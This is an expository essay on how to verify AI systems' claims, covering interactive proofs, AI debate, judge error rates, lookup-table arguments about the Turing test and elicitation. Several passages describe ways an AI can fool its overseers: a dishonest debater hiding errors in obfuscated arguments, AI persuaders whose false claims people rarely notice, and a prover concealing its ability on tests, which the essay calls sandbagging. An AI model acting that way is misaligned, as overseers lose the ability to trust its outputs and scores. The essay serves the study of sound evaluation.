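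The verifier can save work if a few wrong answers wouldn't change the result. Suppose the prover claims that 8,000 of the 10,000 letters in an archive are in French, and the verifier only wants to know whether most of them are. She can read a random sample. If the claim is that no letter mentions a certain person, a single letter could make it false, and a sample will probably miss that letter. Chen and colleagues construct protocols for more complicated claims of the first kind. The prover does most of the work, and the verifier consults the source only for spot checks.

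## When human judgement is the only check

A program can check whether a roster breaks any of the hospital's 31 rules, but not whether the hospital would do better with shorter night shifts. Nor can it check strategy, research taste, or much legal and medical advice. Nobody can write a specification that separates good answers from bad ones in these areas, so a person has to judge each answer. Unlike a program, which applies the same test every time, a person gets tired, overlooks things, and may believe a wrong answer because it is well argued.

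### A verifier who makes mistakes

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* works out what happens when a person does some of the checks wrongly. In its example, an organiser wants to know whether an AI's conference schedule has any conflicts. Suppose the schedule has to meet 100 requirements, such as that no speaker is in two rooms at once, and she checks one at random each time. If the schedule breaks just one requirement, each check has a 1% chance of finding it. She needs 299 passes in a row to reduce the chance of accepting this schedule to 5%. If she does only 90% of her checks correctly, she needs 332 passes.

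Extra checks also give a good schedule more chances to be wrongly rejected. If she wrongly sees a conflict in 1% of her checks, she has a 96% chance of rejecting a perfect schedule before it has passed 332 checks. She would do better to go through the whole list twice and look again at any conflict she finds. This takes about 200 checks, and she misses a single conflict only 1% of the time if her mistakes on the two readings are unrelated.

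Smaller checks are easier to do correctly, but *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* cites a 2020 experiment in which combining them produced an unreliable verdict. Each judge saw only one step of an argument, and judgements of individual steps varied widely.

### Why questioning can fail

Shamir's theorem, IP = PSPACE, covers only computations that have a formula for every step. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) point out that the theorem is false for computations that consult a black box, such as human opinion, citing Chang et al. (1994) and Fortnow (1994).

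Suppose, for example, that a company claims a panel of doctors would approve every one of the million answers its medical chatbot can give. A computer with little memory could settle this claim by asking the panel about each answer in turn. A verifier wants to settle it by questioning the company's AI and consulting the panel only 100 times.

If the claim is true, an honest prover must be able to convince her. Suppose the panel would reject exactly one answer, and she doesn't know which. A dishonest prover can reply to her exactly as the honest one would if the claim were true. She will notice a difference only if one of her 100 consultations is about the bad answer, and the chance of that is about 1 in 10,000. The prover can lie about that answer and tell the truth about all the others, because the panel's opinion of one answer doesn't constrain its opinions of the rest. In the sum-check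 protocol, by contrast, one lie forces the prover to tell others.

### Two systems that argue

If a second AI system can identify the bad answer, it can solve this problem by naming it, so that the panel has to consider only that answer. This is the idea behind *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposite conclusions, and a person decides which one wins.

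In the original version of debate, the honest system might need unlimited computing to win. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a *doubly-efficient* version, in which the honest system does little more work than it would take to solve the problem. In the simplest case, the number of human judgements stays the same however long the computation is.

The hospital could use this to test advice. Suppose the vendor's system recommends shorter night shifts because most of the research supports them. The hospital fixes a list of 300 studies and agrees to accept the claim if more than half are sound and support shorter shifts. An expert needs half a day to judge a study, so judging them all would take 150 days. The vendor's system marks 200 studies as qualifying and gives reasons for its verdict on each of the 300. A rival system then challenges one verdict, and the expert reads only that study. If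 she agrees with the verdict, the vendor's system wins. Otherwise, the rival wins.

Experts often disagree about whether a study is sound. In such cases, the vendor's system predicts what share would call the study flawed, say three quarters. If the rival objects, the hospital asks a number of experts. The vendor's system wins if the actual share is close enough to its prediction.

The guarantee assumes that both systems can predict human judgements accurately, and that the vendor's system writes out its reasoning in a form that people could check in full if they had enough time. Chen and colleagues doubt that one can count on having two equally able systems, one of which is truthful. In the hospital's case, both systems may overlook the same flaw if they are copies of the same model.

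When judgements vary, the conclusion must also hold despite small errors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare asking what share of people in a survey said yes with asking whether the number who said yes is odd or even. One wrong answer hardly affects the share but always changes whether the number is odd or even. Similarly, the conclusion that most of the 300 studies qualify can withstand a few doubtful verdicts if the count is 200, but not even one if it is 151.

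The rival may also be unable to find the flaw, since each study may rest on hundreds of others, and each of those on hundreds more. A dishonest system can then hide an error where an equally capable rival cannot practically find it. Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) address it by also letting the rival win if it shows that the claim depends too heavily on individual pieces of evidence.

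If the vendor's system lists 200 studies as qualifying when at most 150 do, at least 50 of its verdicts are false, so the rival has at least a 25% chance of hitting a false one by picking at random. If that verdict rests on 300 further studies in the same proportion, and each of those on 300 more, the rival has at least a 1 in 64 chance of following a chain of false claims through all three layers. About 190 attempts give it a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, whereas checking the bottom layer alone would mean reading 27 million studies. If the vendor's system lists only 151 studies, the rival objects that a single error would overturn the conclusion, and wins without anyone reading a study. The vendor's system therefore can't use this protocol to prove a true claim that rests on 151 studies against 149. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats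 human judgement as a black box.

### One system and a sample

Chen and colleagues' protocols don't need a rival AI system, and one kind is for claims that stay true even if a few judgements are wrong. For the hospital's simple count, as for the letters in the archive, a random sample is enough. If the claim of 200 is false, at least a quarter of the 200 verdicts are wrong, and an expert who reads 16 of those studies at random has a 99% chance of finding a wrong one. Reading them takes her eight days instead of half a day, but she doesn't have to rely on a second AI system. If the claim is 151, reading 16 studies gives her only about an 11% chance of finding a single wrong verdict.

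The protocol needs more steps when earlier judgements determine which studies to read next. The prover must first commit to its whole record of judgements, so that it can't change them to suit the verifier's later questions. It then proves that its conclusion follows from that record, and the verifier checks a sample of the judgements.

The other kind requires the source to have algebraic structure. If the answers all follow a low-degree polynomial, the verifier can catch a false one by checking a random point, as in the sum-check protocol, and needs to consult the source only once. This protocol assumes that the prover has limited computing power. It can work for a database, because one can extend a table of stored answers into such a polynomial. It would not work for the hospital's expert, because the verifier would ask about a point that corresponds to no actual study, and she would have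 no opinion on it.

Debate and the single-prover protocols both define a correct answer as one the expert would judge correct, so they count a flawed study as sound if it would convince her.

### How easily people are persuaded

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared how well AI systems and skilled humans persuade people. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a person or an AI that argued for it, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who had helped to choose the topics, spent about eight hours preparing, and could win cash prizes. They raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a neutral chat, and the AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more. When 43 of the debaters came back after about eight hours of coaching with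 the AI that had beaten them, the AI was still 4.1 points more persuasive.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it gave. It wrote 294 words per reply, and the debaters wrote 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited its replies to human length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit also cut its factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12.

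Participants were also poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with how strongly participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. Policy opinions have no answer key, so the study doesn't show how often an expert would accept a wrong answer in her own field. But it gives a verifier good reason to doubt her sense that a long, detailed answer must be right.

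*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that used questions with known answers. Each of 369 people read one debate between two AI systems about who was guilty in a detective story. In most debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as logical fallacies, needless jargon or extra length. The tricks shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. Liu and colleagues kept only tricks that had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so ordinary bad rhetoric may have less effect. They also had too few participants to establish the effect of any single trick.

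AI judges also make mistakes, mostly by accepting wrong answers. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), wrongly accepted answers made up at least 70% of the judges' errors in 14 of 20 settings.

### Whether debate or clearer explanations help

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on 507 people. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about a science or technology topic they probably didn't know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Some then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Others questioned a single AI adviser who argued for one of the statements, and their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

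The debate group had started below 50%, the score expected from guessing, partly because Carro and colleagues had deliberately included many people with mistaken beliefs about the topic. Much of the group's improvement only brought it up to chance. Afterwards, the two groups were nine points apart, a gap that could be luck with roughly 100 people in each. The debate group still got more than two in five answers wrong.

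Results for AI judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but lowered the accuracy of the small model Gemma 3 4B from 72% to 48%. *VeRA* (2026) reports a much larger benefit on 195 proposed answers to 58 problems, where 137 of the answers were wrong. A single GPT-5.2 judge accepted 18% of the wrong answers on average, and a debate system accepted 2%. However, the debate system used up to 25 model calls per answer instead of one, so some of the gain may come from the extra checking. It also rejected more than a third of the correct answers.

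Another approach is to train the system to write answers that are easier to check. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* cites a 2024 experiment by Kirchner and colleagues, in which training a model against a weaker verifier made its solutions easier for people to check under time pressure. But it also cites a fact-checking study by Si and colleagues, in which explanations from a language model made people faster but led them to accept convincing wrong answers. The training probably has to punish convincing errors as well as reward clarity, because a system rewarded only for persuading the judge could learn to hide its mistakes better.

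### What a judge's errors do to a score

Suppose a judge accepts every correct answer and 10% of the wrong ones. The effect depends on how good the system is.

| Answers that are correct | Answers the judge accepts | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 100% |
| 5% | 14.5% | 66% |
| 50% | 55% | 9% |
| 90% | 91% | 1% |

Judging errors matter most for claims about very hard problems, where even an excellent system would rarely succeed, and hardly matter for a system that is usually right. Suppose expert judges accept 10% of the wrong answers they see. If a vendor reports that they accepted 14 of its system's 100 answers to very hard problems, probably only four or five of those 14 are correct. The risk of error also grows when a system can try again. If it submits ten wrong answers to the same question, and a judge's mistakes are independent, she has a 65% chance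 of accepting at least one.

If the judge also rejects some correct answers, the verifier can estimate the true success rate with the formula

true rate = (*a* − *f*) / (1 − *f* − *m*),

where *a* is the share of all answers that the judge accepts, *f* is the share of wrong answers she accepts, and *m* is the share of correct answers she rejects. If *a* is 55%, *f* is 10% and *m* is 20%, the true rate is about 64%, so the raw score is too low. When *f* and *m* add up to 1, the formula divides by zero, because the judge accepts right and wrong answers equally often and her verdicts contain no information.

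### Planting wrong answers

To measure *f*, the verifier can secretly mix wrong answers with the system's and count how many of the wrong ones the judge accepts. In a field without a specification, she can create wrong answers by changing something essential in an expert's sound advice, such as a drug dose or a filing deadline. She can also use old cases whose outcome is now known. She should plant some correct answers too, to measure *m* and to detect a judge who has become suspicious of everything.

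A small number of planted answers gives only a rough estimate of *f*. If the judge accepts 5 out of 50, the true value could be anywhere from about 3% to 22%. If she also accepts 25% of the system's answers and never rejects a correct one, the system's true success rate could be anywhere from 4% to 22%, even before allowing for luck in the choice of questions.

The planted answers also have to be as convincing as the system's own mistakes. One way to achieve this is to tell a capable model to defend a wrong answer, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* did with graduate-level science questions. The judge, a smaller AI model called Claude Haiku 4.5, accepted 6% of the wrong answers. It accepted 9% when the defending model was also told that the judge was weaker and that it should keep up a convincing defence, but the difference could be chance.

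These figures don't carry over to harder questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test, the same judge accepted 32% of the same model's wrong first answers, although nobody had told the model to deceive. It accepted only 25% of the correct ones, so its approval was no sign that an answer was right. A verifier therefore has to plant answers to questions as hard as those on the test.

### Other precautions

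*Blind grading* means that judges don't know who wrote each answer, as in First Proof's second batch. Removing the names isn't enough if the AI's answers are recognisably longer, so the verifier should set the same length limit for everyone. The limit also weakens the advantage that Hackenburg and colleagues found. She can include answers from human experts in the same format and compare the AI's score with theirs.

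Several judges are better than one if they make different mistakes. If three judges each accept 10% of wrong answers independently, a majority of them accepts only 2.8%, but if they all accept the same wrong answers, the majority still accepts 10%. Judges should therefore vote before they talk to each other. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, majority votes among people who had read a debate were right 62.5% of the time, up from 43.1% before the debate. Discussion afterwards didn't improve people's accuracy. Increasing a panel of AI judges from three to seven made no significant difference.

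Finally, the judge should ask about the hardest step, which the systems in First Proof's second batch often covered too quickly. Before reading an answer, she can write down which step she expects to be hardest, then ask the system to justify it with a source or calculation she can check herself. For the advice on night shifts, the hardest step might be how the studies separated the effect of shorter shifts from that of extra staff. She should also pick some questions at random from a list she made beforehand, because a system that influences all her questions can lead her away from its mistakes.

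## Inferring general ability from passed challenges

After its system has made 197 valid rosters out of 200, the hospital's vendor would like to sell it to airlines, schools and factories. The new brochure says that the system solves hard planning problems. To get from the hospital's trial to the brochure, a buyer has to accept an argument with three premises:

1. The system passed these challenges.
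2. The challenges represent a wider class of problems.
3. Nothing narrower than a general ability explains the passes.

If all three are true, the system has a general ability to solve problems in the wider class. A fair test with correct marking shows that the system passed. Because the hospital drew the months at random, they represent its own records, and the lower confidence bound of about 96% applies to those records, which contain no airline crews. The passes may also have a narrow explanation. If most of the hospital's nurses work one of three fixed shift patterns, for example, a system that relies on those patterns could fill almost any month in the records and fail completely at an airline.

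### Block's lookup machine

The most extreme narrow explanation is that the system has stored every answer. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy raised this possibility in 1956 as a weakness of the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Block worked it out in detail in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981).

Suppose the test lasts an hour. The number of things a judge could type in that time is enormous but finite. A huge team of programmers writes one sensible reply to every possible opening message, perhaps the reply that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. They then do the same for everything the judge might type next, and continue until they have a tree of conversations that covers the full hour. During the test, the machine finds the branch that matches what the judge has typed so far and prints the next line.

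This machine can respond sensibly to whatever the judge says, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* notes that people often present this thought experiment as a decisive objection to the test.

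Block uses "intelligence" to mean thought or reason, whereas a buyer usually wants to know what the system can do. Under Bellare and Goldreich's definition, the lookup machine has the ability to converse for an hour, because anyone could use it as an oracle for sensible replies. Similarly, a table with a valid roster for every possible month would serve the hospital as well as a clever method would. But the machine's ability ends where its table ends, which is a problem for the brochure. The judge can't tell from an hour of excellent conversation that the machine will have no reply in the 61st minute.

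One objection is that nobody could build Block's machine. Block supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences and that a conversation contains 100 sentences, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that this doesn't matter because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, which one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute.

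### How large the table would have to be

Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, agrees that the machine is conceivable but argues that a judge can rule it out in practice. He first shows that a sample of conversations is evidence about conversations that never took place. Suppose a system has a general capacity for conversation if it would respond sensibly in at least half of all possible conversations. The judge draws *k* of them at random and requires sensible responses in at least 75%. A system without the capacity passes with a probability below e^(−*k*/16), which is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations. This bound is cautious, since even a system that responds sensibly exactly half the time would pass a test of 100 conversations with a probability of only about 1 in 3.5 million.

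A system that passes therefore almost certainly has sensible responses for at least half of all possible conversations. If it works by lookup, it must have stored them, and Shieber estimates whether they would fit in the universe:

- Physics suggests that nothing smaller than about 10⁻³⁵ metres can hold information. At one bit for each cube of that size, a cubic metre holds 10¹⁰⁵ bits.
- The part of the universe that could have affected us has a volume of less than about 10⁷⁹ cubic metres, so it holds at most 10¹⁸⁴ bits. Shieber rounds this up to 10²⁰⁰.
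- English text carries about one bit of information per character, because most letters are easy to guess from the ones before. There are therefore roughly 2ⁿ plausible texts of *n* characters.
- 2ⁿ reaches 10²⁰⁰ when *n* is about 670, which is around 140 words.

At a normal speaking rate, 140 words take less than a minute. The table needs only one reply to each thing the judge might say, so only her words count, and a conversation with equal turns would take about a minute and a half. Storing replies for only half of the texts hardly helps, because halving the table shortens the text it can handle by one character.

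The result also depends little on the physics. If the universe could hold 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, the judge would need about 4,000 characters, still only a few minutes of conversation. More recent theory suggests a limit of about 10¹²⁰ bits, which would reduce the text to about 400 characters. Block had suggested that infinitely divisible matter might make room for his machine, but Shieber says this limit holds however finely matter divides.

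McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, separately estimates that a judge typing messages of up to 500 characters has about 10³⁶⁷ possible opening messages, even if she has to use mostly common words. A table covering only these first messages would be too big to fit in the universe.

The limit is much lower for a real AI model. A model stored in a two-terabyte file has 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, or about 2⁴⁴. By Shieber's reasoning, a lookup table of that size could cover about 44 characters of unpredictable English, roughly one short sentence. A model that answers long, new questions must be doing something other than retrieving stored replies, unless it has access to the internet or to a person.

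### What the estimate depends on

The judge's questions have to be unpredictable. If they carry only a tenth of a bit per character, because she asks what everybody asks, she needs about 6,700 characters instead of 670. If she sticks to topics that the system's maker has prepared for, the calculation doesn't apply. Shieber calls this a "cooked demo". It can convince an audience, because only the person asking the questions knows whether she chose them freely. A transcript of a brilliant conversation is therefore poor evidence for anyone else. The public draw in the roster test partly solves this, because an outsider can repeat it.

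Shieber claims only to have answered Block's objection. His argument rules out a system that has memorised its replies, but it leaves open every other objection to treating a passed test as proof of intelligence.

It is also an open question whether lookup would be unintelligent. McDermott points out that one could take any program, run it on every possible input and store the results. He argues that if the original program deserves credit for intelligence, the stored version may deserve some too, since it is just a faster form of the same program. On this view, Block's mistake is to look at the simple device that searches the table instead of at the table.

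### Small methods that are also narrow

A table of the products of all pairs of ten-digit numbers would need almost 10²⁰ entries, but the method for long multiplication fits on one page. A verifier who tests a few hundred random products can rule out a memorised partial table. She then knows that the system has a compact method, but that method may be useless for anything except multiplication, so the test doesn't establish general ability.

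Small rules can also replace large parts of Block's tree. One of McDermott's examples is a judge who says, "My name is Pradeep", and later asks the machine what her name is. A pure lookup machine needs a separate branch for every name she might give, while a program that stores the name and prints it later needs only one. Block suggested a hybrid machine, with a fairly small set of stored conversations plus tricks like those in Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA. ELIZA, a 1960s program about 200 lines long, imitated a psychiatrist by looking for keywords. If a user mentioned her father, it might ask what else came to mind when she thought of him. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

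McDermott objects that nobody has shown how a short list of such tricks could get a program through an hour of determined questioning. The program would have to keep track of topics, draw conclusions and work out what the judge meant, and he thinks building it would amount to serious AI research. This is a good reason to doubt that ELIZA's successors could pass a long test that can cover any subject. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that they could pass a test on one subject, because the fewer kinds of question a test contains, the more likely a few rules are to cover them all.

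### Pseudointelligence

Whether a narrow method passes also depends on the evaluator. Murty, Paradise and Sharma (2023), in *Pseudointelligence*, argue that a claim of intelligence is meaningful only relative to a stated kind of evaluator. They borrow the idea from the theory of pseudorandomness, which they explain with a coin toss. Tessa tosses a coin and Obi calls heads or tails. If Obi has only his eyes, the toss is random enough to be fair. If he has sensors that measure how the coin leaves her hand and a computer that can work out how it will land, he can call it correctly every time, so the same toss is no longer random enough. Cryptographers call a source of numbers pseudorandom against a class of observers if none of them can do more than slightly better than chance at telling it from a truly random source.

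Murty and colleagues replace the truly random source with an ideal performer, written μ, that always gives acceptable answers. An evaluator *e* questions either μ or the model *g* over several rounds, without seeing inside, and then accepts or rejects it. The evaluator fails to distinguish them, within a margin ε, if

|Pr[*e* accepts *g*] − Pr[*e* accepts μ]| ≤ ε.

If a tester accepts the ideal performer 98% of the time and the model 95% of the time, the rates differ by 3 percentage points, so she can't distinguish them with a margin of 5 points.

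The full definition applies to a method of training models, because Murty and colleagues regard intelligence as the ability to learn many capabilities. The training method uses examples of a capability to produce a model. A second method uses separate examples to produce an evaluator for that capability. The training method is *pseudointelligent*, relative to these evaluators and a stated class of capabilities, if, for every capability in the class, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that the evaluator can't distinguish the model from the ideal performer. Both methods may need more examples as ε and δ shrink.

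A stronger evaluator can refute a claim that a weaker one accepts. Suppose a system multiplies only the first two digits of each number, fills the remaining places with zeros and corrects the final digit. For 6,701 × 8,923 it gives 59,630,003. An evaluator who works in her head can check that the answer is close to 60 million and ends in 3, so she accepts it, as she would accept the true product. An evaluator with a pocket calculator gets 59,793,023 and immediately rejects the system's answer. The system is pseudointelligent only against the first kind of evaluator, at least for this one capability.

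Something similar happened in First Proof's second batch, where the referees found an error that they thought a non-specialist would struggle to notice.

An evaluator can also be weak because her questions never change. Suppose the hospital tests whether a system can recognise months that have no valid roster, and every such month in its collection has more than 40 leave requests. A system that only counts requests gets a perfect score. An evaluator who suspects this can build a solvable month with 60 requests and an unsolvable one with five, and the shortcut fails on both. Murty and colleagues therefore want evaluators to adapt their questions to earlier answers, and they argue that resources for evaluation should grow with resources for building models. They also reject self-evaluation as support for a claim of intelligence if the evaluator comes directly from the trained model. Such an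 evaluator is likely to share the model's blind spots.

The definition doesn't specify how strong a verifier has to be, because Murty and colleagues leave the necessary bounds to later work. It is also hard to apply to problems that nobody can solve, since there are no examples of ideal answers to learn from. For those problems, the verifier needs answers that she can check directly. A complete check settles whether a given Sudoku grid is correct, and no stronger evaluator will overturn that verdict. But a stronger evaluator may still find another kind of Sudoku that the system can't solve.

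### Can one problem stand for all the others?

No one can test a system on every kind of problem, so it would help to have one problem that represents the rest. Complexity theory has such problems. A *reduction* is a fast method for translating any instance of one problem into an instance of another, so that a solution to the second yields a solution to the first. A problem in NP is *complete* if every problem in NP reduces to it. Sudoku on grids of any size is complete, so someone could translate the hospital's April roster into an enormous Sudoku, have the system solve it and translate the solution back into a roster.

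This works only if the system can solve the particular grids the translation produces. They may look nothing like the grids in a puzzle book or a random test, and a system that solves 99% of random grids may fail on all of them. So even where a complete problem exists, passing a sample of it does not establish that the system can solve everything else.

Yampolskiy (2012), in *AI-Complete CAPTCHAs as Zero Knowledge Proofs*, applies the idea to human-level AI. He calls a problem *AI-complete* if people can solve it and any other problem people can solve can be quickly converted into it. A system that could solve an AI-complete problem could therefore solve any problem that people can.

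He proposes a test for an inventor who has secretly built such a system and wants to prove it without revealing how it works. The inventor accepts a task too large for all of humanity to finish in time, such as describing 100 billion random images in two minutes. Human graders then pick descriptions at random and compare them with what a person would have written. In another version, the system takes one hour to finish a task that would take people 50 billion hours. Even if all seven billion people on Earth shared the work, they would need about seven hours, so people can't have done it in one.

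The size of the test is a good way to rule out hidden human workers, but not a narrow machine, because a program that can only describe images could describe 100 billion of them. To infer general ability, the graders need to know that describing images is AI-complete, and the evidence for that is weak. Yampolskiy cites a 1992 encyclopedia that lists vision and language understanding among the problems believed to be AI-complete. He also describes a related definition from 2003, under which an AI problem counts as hard partly because AI researchers agree that it is, though a better program could end that agreement.

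Some reductions between AI tasks are genuine. For example, a system that understands speech can also understand writing, because ordinary software can read the text aloud to it. The claim that the Turing test is AI-complete rests on a simpler reduction. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) explains that a judge can turn any problem into a question and ask it during the test. That is true, but it makes the test complete only because the test already includes every question. A system that could answer all of them would have a general ability, but one that has passed the test has answered only the few dozen that the judge happened to ask.

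The Turing test also rewards human-like answers, which may be wrong. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* cites Turing's remark that the machine wouldn't try to get arithmetic problems right, since a person would often make mistakes. A system that passes might therefore fail at a hard problem in a convincingly human way. Because Yampolskiy's definition covers only problems that people can solve, even solving a real AI-complete problem wouldn't show whether a system can do more than people can.

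Proving that a task is complete for general intelligence would require an exact definition of the problems that reduce to it. NP can be defined in a few lines, but nobody has a definition that covers everything people can do. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) raises the same objection to an attempted proof that a machine can't feasibly learn human-like behaviour from examples. Nobody can prove a reduction to a problem about human behaviour without a mathematical definition of how people behave in each situation, although researchers could perhaps check it empirically.

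A newer candidate for a universal test doesn't rely on human behaviour. King's College London's *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence* (2025) describes SuperARC, which Hector Zenil and his team based on a mathematical link between compression and prediction. Given the sequence 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, a program that prints these five numbers reproduces the sequence but can't continue it, while a program that squares 1, 2, 3 and so on also predicts 36. The team found that the leading language models of the time mostly gave the "print" kind of answer, and that newer versions sometimes did worse than older ones. Those models are now out of date, so the results are weak evidence about current systems. The mathematical link doesn't make the test universal either, because finding the rule behind a short sequence is one task, and no known reduction turns a nurse roster or a legal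 question into it.

### Evidence about transfer

Without a reduction, we need experiments to find out whether ability on one task carries over to another. The most direct experiment is to change the task in a way that should matter only if a particular narrow explanation is true. The hospital could rename the nurses and shuffle the list, which shouldn't affect a system that understands the rules. It could also add a 32nd rule, which should defeat a system that has adapted old rosters.

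Several results from 2026 show how much such changes can reveal. Luck and colleagues' certified model failed most new questions of the same kind. The AI persuaders lost their advantage over coached debaters under a limit on length and speed, which suggests that their strength is narrower than a general skill at persuasion. The three systems that adapted a published proof to First Proof's Möbius band problem did show transfer, but only to a closely related problem.

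An AI's ability can also vary widely across tasks that sound alike. GPT-6 Astra alone solved most of the problems in First Proof's third batch but only 2 of the 68 conjectures in the scored run of FrontierMath Erdős. Both tests require proofs in research mathematics, but only First Proof used problems that somebody had already solved. The claim that the model can do research mathematics fits the first result much better than the second.

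The comparison also shows that a benchmark's name can suggest a broader ability than its questions measure. A low Erdős score may reflect weak mathematics, weak Lean skills or too small a budget. A high score is also ambiguous if shortcuts or leaked questions could have produced it. A verifier should therefore consider what else could have produced a score before accepting it as a measure of the ability the benchmark is named for.

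### Why varied success counts for more

Evidence may still support a claim of general ability. In the 1970s the philosopher James Moor defended the Turing test as a source of good evidence rather than proof. Douglas Stalker replied that the evidence supports intelligence only if intelligence best explains the machine's success, and he preferred to explain that success by the program it was running. To settle such a disagreement, a verifier should look for challenges on which the rival explanations predict different results.

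Suppose she thinks the system either has a general ability and succeeds at 90% of new kinds of planning task, or has a narrow method that happens to work for 30% of them. She starts out thinking the narrow explanation is 100 times as likely. Each success at a new kind of task is three times as probable if the ability is general, so it multiplies the odds of a general ability by three. After four successes, she still slightly prefers the narrow explanation. After five, the odds are about 2.4 to 1 for a general ability, and after ten they are about 590 to 1. A failure divides the odds by seven, because its probability is 10% if the ability is general and 70% if the method is narrow.

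To support a claim of general ability, the successes have to be at different kinds of task. An AI that has solved one nurse roster will probably solve the next whether it has general ability or only a narrow method for rosters, so another thousand rosters barely change the odds between the two explanations. Ten tasks that look different but can be solved by the same trick count as one. The tasks also have to be new to the AI, because leaked tasks or answers could explain all the successes.

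Success across varied tasks is the best reply to someone who explains away each success with another narrow trick. A rule about shift patterns might explain success at scheduling nurses, but not airline crews, school timetables and factory orders as well. The critic can propose a separate trick for each, but the combined explanation becomes less plausible with every trick it needs, especially if the verifier chose the tasks after the vendor froze the system. If the system has a thousand separate tricks that cover nearly everything users ask, most of them won't notice the difference, though it will show up on a task unlike any the tricks were made for.

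The calculation depends on what counts as a new kind of task, and there is no complete list of planning problems to sample from. The verifier can make the claim testable by compiling her own list, for example by asking 300 employers for their hardest planning problem and picking 60 of those problems at random. The result then applies to problems that such employers would name.

A buyer who knows what she wants the system for can avoid most of these difficulties. If the hospital also wants the system to schedule ambulances, it can draw 59 past ambulance schedules and test the system on those, instead of trying to infer from the rosters whether the system can plan in general.

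## Reading a weak or failed demonstration

Since its system deleted the leave requests, the vendor has had to answer whether the system could also break into the hospital's protected copy of them. This time the vendor would prefer the system to fail. The hospital builds a sealed replica of its network, instructs the system to get into the protected copy and runs 59 attempts, all of which fail.

A single success would have shown that the system can break in under the test conditions. The failures show only that, with 95% confidence, the success rate is below 5% for this system with these instructions, tools and time limits. The arithmetic is the same as for perfect scores. A test result is a *lower bound* on ability, because the system may be able to do more than it did in the test.

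The system may be unable to break in. But the hospital may instead have given it poor instructions, left out a tool it needed or stopped each attempt too early. Astra, for example, would have failed to disprove the first Erdős problem if its budget had been metered correctly. The task may also be faulty, for instance if the replica lacks a weak point that the real network has. Or the system may have been able to break in but chosen not to.

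Interactive proofs don't help explain a failed demonstration, because they stop a prover from claiming too much, not too little. Completeness means only that an able prover can pass. In Bellare and Goldreich's definition, the extractor has to work only if the prover's chance of acceptance exceeds the error κ, so nothing follows about a prover who never passes. Better questions alone can't distinguish an unable prover from an able one who is hiding its ability, because the able prover can give any answer that the unable one would give. Someone who names the right cola 10 times out of 20 may be unable to taste the difference, or may be hiding that she can.

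Sometimes the verifier can show that the prover lacks an ability without needing its cooperation. For example, a system with no connection to the outside world can't send an email. For most abilities, she has to rely on failed attempts as evidence.

### Getting a system to do its best

*Elicitation* is the attempt to get a system to perform as well as it can, through better instructions, tools, further training or more computing. It can change a score a lot. When OpenAI kept GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning between moves in the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games and summarised long records instead of cutting them, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. It also generated less text, about a sixth as much as before. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

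Those are the company's figures for its own product, but ARC Prize found an even larger effect when it tested GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort. At the "low" level, Astra scored 17.5% with the plain harness and 98.0% with OpenAI's features. With reasoning switched off, it scored 35.2% on the plain harness, so more reasoning didn't always help. Spending more didn't always help either, since the best run on that harness was also the cheapest. An evaluator who had tried only the "low" setting on the plain harness could have honestly reported that Astra was bad at these games.

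*Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's ability is only a claim about a testing configuration if it leaves out how the testers elicited that ability. It cites METR work in which differences in elicitation mattered much more than differences between model versions on certain tasks.

Testers have no obvious point at which to stop trying to improve a model's performance. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that some way to improve it will always remain, and that a technique discovered after release may show that the model needed stronger safeguards. One cautious rule is to put in more effort than an attacker would, but the paper describes this as probably excessive and leaves the right amount open. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) adds that whether a system shows an ability depends in practice on how skilfully the user asks, which makes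 it particularly hard to be sure that an ability is absent.

### Sandbagging

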